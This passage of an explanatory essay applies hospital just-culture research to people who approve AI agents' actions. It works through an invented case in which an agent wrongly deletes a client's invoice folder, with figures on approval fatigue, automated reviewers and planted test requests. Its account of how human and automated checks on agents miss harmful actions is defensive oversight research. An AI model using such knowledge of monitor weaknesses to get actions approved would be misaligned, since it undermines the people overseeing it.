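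Hospitals probably should send more feedback, but these surveys can't establish that feedback causes reporting, so they don't justify worrying less about punishment. Reporting could instead lead to feedback, because a ward that files many reports has more to get feedback about. A good head nurse might also encourage reports, explain what came of them and treat people fairly, which would raise all three scores. And since the same people answer all the questions in one sitting, a nurse who likes her hospital may mark everything high.

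The surveys also measure staff's perception of how often people report errors, which may differ from the actual rate. In Jeddah, the average score for reporting was fairly high, at 74%, but 44% of the nurses had not reported any events in the past year. Some of them may have had nothing to report, but it's unlikely that this was true of all of them.

Nurses' reported views on punishment depend heavily on how researchers ask about it. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* (Logroño, Al-Lenjawi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 212 nurses at a large hospital in Qatar with a questionnaire designed for just culture, and 75% of the answers were positive. An earlier survey of nurses in Qatar used a general safety questionnaire and found only 23% positive about the response to errors. The 75% figure averages six topics, including how easy the reporting system is to use. On the topic closest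 to punishment, whether the hospital treats people fairly after an error, 53% of the answers were positive.

Experience in aviation also suggests that feedback and protection both matter. Reason describes a NASA program that collects American pilots' reports of their own errors. The aviation regulator waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, has had a clean record for five years, and was not involved in an accident or a crime. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns in a newsletter. Reports grew from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 2,000 a month in the mid-1990s. British Airways promised its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident, and sent them a monthly bulletin on the findings. Its reports more than tripled in five years. Both organizations offered protection and feedback together,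 as Denmark's air traffic agency later did, so it is unclear how well either would have worked alone.

### Do just-culture programs work?

Any test of whether these programs increase reporting must first check that hospitals claiming to have one really do. In 2007 Pennsylvania's patient safety authority surveyed 118 hospitals, and 59% said they had fully adopted just culture. The authority then sought volunteers for a closer look. *Gap Assessment of Hospitals' Adoption of the Just Culture Principles* (Barger, Marella and Charney, 2011) reports the results from ten hospitals, where safety officers compared their own policies, investigations and disciplinary records with Marx's model. Together the hospitals scored 62 out of 220 points, and one hospital earned 20 of those 62.

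| Practice | Hospitals, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Does not discipline staff for human error unless they were reckless | 8 |
| Bases discipline on the person's choice, whatever harm resulted | 3 |
| Managers consistently console staff after human error | 3 |
| Managers consistently coach staff after at-risk behavior | 2 |
| Policies define human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior | 1 |

The total makes the hospitals look more punitive than they were. Eight out of ten were already doing the most important thing, not punishing honest mistakes, and they lost many of their points over definitions and procedures. But staff can't rely on an unwritten practice. Managers and other leaders at the same hospitals tended to agree that managers there disciplined people for mistakes, regardless of what the records showed. They also thought staff were more likely to report their own mistakes when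 a patient had been harmed (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than when one could have been (0.31). If they were right, the hospitals were missing reports that could have warned them before anyone got hurt.

Edwards (2018) surveyed hospitals for *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, and the vast majority of the 270 that answered said they had adopted just culture. They reported no improvement in how punitively they responded to error, and hospitals that had gone further with just culture had no better quality ratings. Edwards concludes that just culture is not enough to create a hospital free of blame.

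Edwards's results are stronger evidence against the way hospitals have adopted just culture than against the idea itself. If most of the 270 hospitals resembled the Pennsylvania volunteers, many had adopted little more than the name. Nearly all hospitals claim to have a just culture, so there are few others to compare them with, and any effect is hard to detect. A quality rating also depends on many things besides how managers treat a nurse who has made a mistake. Still, if announcing a just culture made a large difference on its own, Edwards should have seen some sign of it.

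*From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports much more encouraging results from an 800-bed hospital in Cairo. All 70 head nurses took a course in just culture, and 400 staff nurses answered surveys before and after it. The staff nurses became less inclined to stay silent and said that they reported errors more often and more accurately. The effect sizes were about 1.5, which is very large given that the staff nurses had not taken the course.

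Several things could have inflated those gains. The study had no control group, and the hospital was also working to meet new national accreditation requirements on patient safety, which could have encouraged reporting without the course. The nurses described their own behavior on a questionnaire soon after their supervisors had learned the right answers. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The head nurses' average knowledge score rose from 61.0 to 88.5, and the typical spread of scores was about 8. That makes the effect size about 3.4, but the paper gives 1.3.

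A control group would deal with the accreditation problem. Suppose a hospital trains the head nurses on half of its wards first, and reports rise from 20 a month to 32 on those wards and from 20 to 28 on the others. Since reports rose by 8 a month on the wards without the training, the course probably added only about 4 of the 12 extra reports on the trained wards. Counting reports would also avoid relying on nurses' descriptions of themselves, and the hospital could check the counts against a sample of medical records from every ward.

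Controlled studies of just-culture programs seem to be very rare, even though hospitals have been adopting the programs for more than twenty years. Hospitals may see little reason to run one. Few managers would want to delay fairer treatment on half of their wards to create a control group, and a chief executive who has announced a just culture has little to gain from learning that it made no difference.

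Reason describes older Swedish research on workplace accidents, in which a new scheme for reporting incidents brought in more suggestions from workers but did not significantly reduce accidents. In a follow-up study, researchers also trained people to recognize and interpret critical incidents. Accidents were as frequent as before, but the severity of injuries fell by 56%. This fits OIG's finding that hospital staff often don't recognize harm as something to report. Training staff to recognize incidents may be more useful than only reassuring them.

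### Recording errors that involve AI

If hospital staff overlook familiar kinds of harm, they are likely to overlook an AI's part in causing harm. Suppose an AI agent reviews test results and proposes canceling a patient's follow-up scan because an earlier scan was clear, but the earlier scan was of a different organ. A nurse approves the cancellation, and doctors find the patient's tumor four months late. Whoever fills in the incident report can write "follow-up scan canceled in error by nurse," which is true but leaves out the agent. If the same thing happens on three wards, the hospital will have three reports of nurse error, none of which records the agent's mistake.

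The standard forms do little to prevent this. The federal Common Formats, a set of definitions that American hospitals can use for incident reports, include a category for problems with health information technology, but it covers a crashed server as well as a bad proposal from an agent. In 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (OIG) recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm and a way of classifying it. That work would be a natural opportunity to add AI. The agencies accepted the recommendation, but OIG still lists it as unimplemented.

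A stricter rule applies when the AI counts as a medical device, as software that reads scans usually does. American hospitals have ten working days to report any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the rule doesn't cover near misses. An agent that only handles appointments may not count as a medical device, even though canceling the wrong appointment can be just as harmful.

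The main American guidance so far is voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published recommendations on using AI responsibly. They encourage hospitals to share AI-related safety events confidentially, without identifying details, through bodies such as patient safety organizations. These organizations collect reports from many hospitals, and federal law restricts the use of the reports in court. This resembles the protection that Danish controllers have, and hospitals that use the same agent could learn from each other's mistakes. But in OIG's sample, hospitals sent the authorities only a third of the harm reports they were required to send, so a voluntary scheme will probably receive reports of only a small fraction of AI errors.

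Hospitals could find some unreported near misses by searching an agent's logs for approvals that staff soon reversed. If nurses approve 2,000 proposals in a month and undo 30 of them within ten minutes, those 30 are probably near misses, and listing them takes almost no work. Someone other than the nurses' manager would still have to ask them why they approved each proposal and what made them change their minds. British Airways used to do something similar. It scanned its aircraft's flight recorders for events outside safe limits, and if one was serious enough, a representative of the pilots' union discussed it with the crew and kept their names from management.

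## A just-culture review of one agent approval, step by step

A company that uses AI agents could adapt the hospitals' written questions to review an approval that went wrong. The company and the accident below are invented.

The company runs computer systems for other businesses. AI agents do the routine maintenance, and forty approvers each handle 150 requests in one daily shift. One request in 500 is harmful, and careful review catches 60% of the harmful ones.

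Late in a shift, an approver receives her 118th request. An agent proposes deleting a storage area called "export-tmp", which belongs to a chain of car repair shops. The screen shows the agent's explanation that nobody has opened the area for 90 days, followed by the command. She approves after nine seconds. No person had opened the area, but a billing program had been saving invoices there every night. The company's backups skip anything labeled "tmp", so the repair shops lose three weeks of invoices.

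### Bad luck and carelessness

In 150 requests, an approver sees 150 / 500 = 0.3 harmful ones on average. She misses 40% of them, so she approves 0.12 harmful requests a shift, or about one every eight shifts. Forty approvers approve 4.8 a day. Most do little damage, because someone restores the files or nobody needed them. If one in a hundred causes a serious loss, the company will have one about every three weeks, even if everyone reviews carefully.

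Each approver will approve an average of 2.4 harmful requests over 20 shifts. If all forty approvers are equally careful, about four will approve none and about four will approve five or more, purely by chance. A manager comparing their records would wrongly conclude that four were excellent employees and four were bad ones.

Real approvers differ. Suppose half of them catch 80% of harmful requests and the other half catch 40%. A careful approver would then approve 0.06 harmful requests a shift and a careless one 0.18, so the lost invoices are some evidence that the approver is careless. But if the company dismissed someone after every serious loss, about a quarter of the people it dismissed would be careful.

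### How the assumptions compare with real approvals

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person for approval. At that ratio, 150 requests a shift would come from about 2,100 actions, which is plausible for someone overseeing several agents. An automated reviewer denied seven of the 720, or about one in 100. Some of those denials were probably false alarms, so one harmful request in 500 is a reasonable but rough guess.

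Approvers might catch 60% of harmful requests if they had few requests to review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or refuse all 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. They spent about eight seconds on each request and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. But seven of the 18 actions went beyond the instructions, whereas the invented approver meets a harmful request only about once every three shifts.

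People seem to catch far fewer dangerous commands in a long session. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for automated approval, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so employees protecting real systems may do better. The testers who got through that many requests may also have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

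People reviewing finished work did better than Anthropic's testers, but still missed most errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible checks, and the programmers knew those checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects.

The table applies each catch rate to the invented company, which receives 12 harmful requests a day.

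| Share caught | Where the figure comes from | Harmful approvals per approver per shift | Harmful approvals a day, all approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Assumed; close to Yan | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues | 0.18 | 7.3 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | 0.29 | 11.4 |

Surveys also suggest that many people review lightly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 48% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they may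 review less carefully than they reported.

Claude Code users refuse few requests, 7% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 3% in the company's later figures, but this is weaker evidence. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect approver would refuse only 0.2% of requests.

### Saving what the screen showed

Before anyone interviews the approver, the company should save a copy of the screen she was shown and record which parts she could see without scrolling. It should also note how many requests were waiting and which versions of the agent and the screen were running. This is urgent because the designer may change the screen within days, and investigators would then judge her by a display she never saw.

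*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. Here the log would show that the agent had checked only for visits by people. Many organizations could not produce such a record. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did, and Huang reports that only 28% of organizations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person.

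The saved screen would also show that the approver read the agent's explanation before the command. When Anthropic built an automated reviewer for its coding agent, it removed the agent's explanations from the reviewer's input so that a persuasive but mistaken reason could not sway the decision. In our invented case, the designer put the same kind of text at the top of a tired person's screen. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing the system's own warning first, because a calm explanation can accompany a dangerous command.

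The approver's screen did not show what the deletion would do to the billing program. Approval requests often have this weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

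### Would a colleague have approved it?

The substitution test works best when the company runs it as an experiment. It could slip the same request into the queues of ten colleagues late in a shift, without explanation and with the approve button disconnected. Simply asking colleagues what they would have done is much less useful, because they would already know about the lost invoices.

The request has to be the same one, because some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. In Yan's study, 88% of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let it post publicly about the user's trip. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

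Suppose four of the ten colleagues approve the deletion. Read literally, the test counts against the approver, because most of her colleagues refused. But the company assumes that careful people miss 40% of harmful requests, so it should expect about four approvals in ten. Each of the six who refused also has about a 91% chance of approving some other harmful request within 20 shifts. The company should therefore also ask whether a colleague with the same workload would probably make a mistake like this within a month. If none of the ten approves the deletion, she probably missed something obvious, and the company should find out why.

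If she says that she looked at the request and felt sure, she may be telling the truth, even though she was wrong. When the programmers failed to fix a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Her confidence is therefore poor evidence that she checked the request properly.

The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code. The company should compare her nine seconds with how long her colleagues take to approve a deletion. If they take about as long, her speed reflects how the whole team works.

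### Who controlled the rest

The approver in this invented case made none of the six choices that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists as shaping an approval step: what people approve, in how much detail, what triggers a request, which answers they can give, how the system limits fatigue and what information it shows.

| What contributed to the loss | Who controlled it | What they could have done |
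|---|---|---|
| 150 requests a shift | Deployer | Hire more approvers, or let agents do safe work in a sandbox without asking |
| Permission to delete clients' storage for good | Deployer | Hold deleted data for 30 days |
| Backups that skip "tmp" | Deployer | Back up everything that a program still uses |
| The agent's test for unused storage | Designer | Count visits by programs as well as people |
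| A screen with a reason, a command and two buttons | Designer | Show the last use of any kind, and offer "hold" as a third answer |
| The approval | Approver | Look up recent activity, ask a colleague or refuse |

Some approvers have more control than this. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. An approver who chose the broader option would share responsibility for the permissions. But companies shouldn't expect individuals to set good limits without help. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between activities explained only 2%. Habit seems to matter more than the risks of the task. Yan had another 35 people write standing rules for the assistant. They chose "ask"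 for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about actions that were out of bounds, they approved two-thirds of them.

The deployer could also have prevented far more harm than the approvers could. If all forty approvers raised their catch rate from 60% to 70%, they would approve 3.6 harmful requests a day instead of 4.8. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, and at that rate it would let through only 1.3 of the company's 12 daily harmful requests. A person reviewing the rest might add little, since the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

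The check would probably do worse on the company's own requests. An earlier version let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from Anthropic employees' real sessions. Holding deleted data for 30 days is a simpler precaution, and it would have saved the invoices no matter what anyone approved.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure because a different party is responsible for each: specifying an agent's limits, building those limits into the system, getting the agent to comply with them, and inspecting what it did. The deployer failed at specification by never requiring a waiting period. It also failed at inspection if nobody had reviewed earlier deletions, which might have revealed the agent's mistake. The designer is responsible for the agent's faulty test for whether something is unused.

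If several of her colleagues approve the same request, the company should console the approver, compensate the repair shops and change its deletion rule. Reminding everyone to be careful would achieve little. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more casually, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Even a fresh failure may not keep people alert for long. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

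### How different facts would change the result

| Changed fact | Approver | Deployer | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Console | Most of the responsibility | A substantial share |
| She ignored a clear warning that seldom appears | Most; coach or discipline her | Some, for permanent deletion | Little for the screen; still some for the faulty test |
| She ignored a warning that appears all the time | Little; coach her | Some | Most, if it set the warning's threshold |
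| She skipped the review to meet a quota | Little | Nearly all | Unchanged |
| Her manager had called approval a formality | Almost none | Nearly all | Unchanged |
| The vendor had called approval a formality | Almost none | Some, for not testing the claim | Most |

Suppose the screen had warned the approver that a program used the storage area yesterday. How serious it was to ignore the warning depends on how often such warnings are right. If the system flags one request a shift and catches every harmful one, three in ten flagged requests are harmful, and someone who clicks through the warning without looking has taken a serious risk. If the system flags 30 requests a shift and still catches every harmful one, only one in 100 flagged requests is harmful, and approvers will learn from experience that the warning means very little. Discipline is appropriate only if the approver understood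 the danger and went ahead anyway. If she had stopped noticing the warning, the company should coach her.

A quota moves responsibility to whoever set it. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* had three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." The software seldom imposes such a deadline. In four of the five systems tested for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, an unanswered request waits. The company should check what happened to approvers who fell behind. If managers reprimanded them, the approver had little choice. If managers didn't mind, or if the approver also skipped reviews on quiet shifts, the quota is a weaker excuse.

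Sometimes a manager tells new approvers that the agent has already checked everything and that their approval is required only because clients expect it. An approver who believes this has no reason to look closely, and the company can't fairly blame her for failing to. The company has also misled its clients if it sells them human oversight. If the vendor made the claim, the vendor bears most of the responsibility, but the company could easily have tested the claim by planting a few bad requests.

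### What silence costs

The approvers catch 60% of the 12 harmful requests each day, or 7.2. Suppose the agent's faulty test for unused storage causes 5% of the harmful requests. Approvers then catch 7.2 × 0.05 = 0.36 of these a day. If they report half of what they catch, the company receives 0.18 reports of this fault a day and needs about 56 days to receive ten. If blame halves reporting, it needs about 111 days.

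While the company waits, the fault produces 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 harmful requests a day, and approvers let through 40% of them, or 0.24 a day. If the designer repairs the fault as soon as the tenth report arrives, approvers will have let through about 13 harmful requests in the first case and 27 in the second, so blaming one person for one mistake would lead to about 13 more harmful approvals.

The halving of reports is an assumption. It matches the uncertain figure for Dutch controllers, but a dismissal may frighten people less than a criminal charge. The company may also need fewer than ten reports to find the fault. If a good investigator recognized it after three, the wait would be 17 days without blame and 33 days with it, which is still about double.

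The agent's log records every refusal, but the fault would be hard to find from the log alone because people refuse requests for many harmless reasons. If the approvers refuse 3% of requests, as Claude Code users do, the log gains 180 refusals a day, and the fault accounts for 0.36 of them. An investigator would have to go through about 500 refusals to find one caused by the fault. An approver who explained that refusal in a sentence would save the investigator this work.

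Caught mistakes are also useful for testing safeguards. The 52 dangerous actions that exposed the weakness in Anthropic's automated reviewer came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

### A channel for reporting errors and near misses

The easiest place to report a near miss is beside the "refuse" button, where an approver could tick a box marked "this would have done harm". The system would attach the request, a screenshot and the agent's log. She would add a sentence about what was wrong and, if willing, what nearly made her approve it. An approver who discovers she has already approved something harmful would open the same form from her list of past requests.

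Some approvers will be nervous about using it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 46% of developers feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or had stopped thinking of as their own. The company should therefore put its protections in writing before anyone needs them.

| Material | Who sees it | Can the company use it against the approver? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own account | Two readers outside her chain of command | No, unless an exception applies |
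| The agent's log and the saved screen | The readers, managers and the affected client | Not for a mistake she reports within three days of noticing it, unless an exception applies |
| Evidence of intended harm, intoxication, conscious disregard of a serious risk, or tampering with records | A panel that includes other approvers | Yes |
| Findings and repairs | All approvers, the affected client and the designer | They name no approver |

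As in Denmark, the protection covers the mistake as well as the report. The company can still retrain her or move her to other work if she isn't safe in the job, provided it would do the same for someone whose mistake did no damage. The policy also has to state that a court could demand her account and that the company must still file any incident report the law requires.

One reader should be a working approver, who knows what a late shift is like, and the other should be an engineer with the authority to change the agent's permissions. Gaube and colleagues separate people who correct single outputs from people who can redesign the system, and the channel connects the two groups. Even if approvers reported all 7.2 near misses a day, and each took 15 minutes to investigate, the readers would need less than two hours a day between them.

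Within two working days, the readers should tell the reporter whether the problem is new and what they will do about it. If they decide to change nothing, they should explain why. When the designer repairs a fault, everyone who reported it should hear about the repair. A short monthly list of faults and repairs would let the other approvers know what to watch for.

### Does protection let careless approvers off?

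An approver who skipped her reviews on a quiet shift could sometimes escape discipline by reporting the damage within three days and saying that she had missed the problem, because the readers might not be able to prove otherwise.

Accidents are a poor way to find careless people. Over 20 shifts, someone who catches 60% of harmful requests can expect to approve 2.4 of them, and someone who catches only 20% can expect to approve 4.8. Actual counts vary by chance, so the two people's likely ranges overlap a great deal, and the company would notice only some of the approvals.

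Planted requests work much better. The company could add one dangerous-looking test request at a random time in each shift, and approving it would do nothing. After 20 shifts, a person who catches 60% of tests has about a 98% chance of having caught at least eight, while a person who catches 20% has only about a 3% chance. The company would know who needed help before any client lost data.

Staff should know that the tests exist, and poor results should lead first to coaching or fewer requests. If most of the team fails, the company should change the job. If one person keeps failing despite training and a manageable workload, the company can take that person off approvals without using anything from a confidential report.

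### Does protection deny victims the facts?

The repair shops need to know what they lost, how it happened, whether anyone can recover it and what the company has changed. Almost all of that comes from the agent's log, the saved screen and the company's settings, which the policy lets them see. They can learn that an approver accepted the deletion after nine seconds, that it was her 118th request and that the company's backups had skipped the invoices. The company withholds her name and the account she gave in private.

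Her account may occasionally contain something that the records don't, such as a manager's instruction to approve everything before a deadline. The readers should then try to confirm it from other sources, for example by asking other approvers or checking messages, and include it in the findings if they can. If they can't, the repair shops may never hear of it. That is a drawback, but without the promise of confidentiality she might not have mentioned the instruction at all.

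A company could also abuse the policy by calling everything confidential. Vanderbilt kept a fatal error from regulators even without such a policy. The policy should therefore entitle clients to the log and the saved screen by a fixed date, and to payment for their losses without waiting for a finding that the approver was careless. The repair shops could then rebuild their invoices while the company worked out why its agent mistook a billing folder for an abandoned one.
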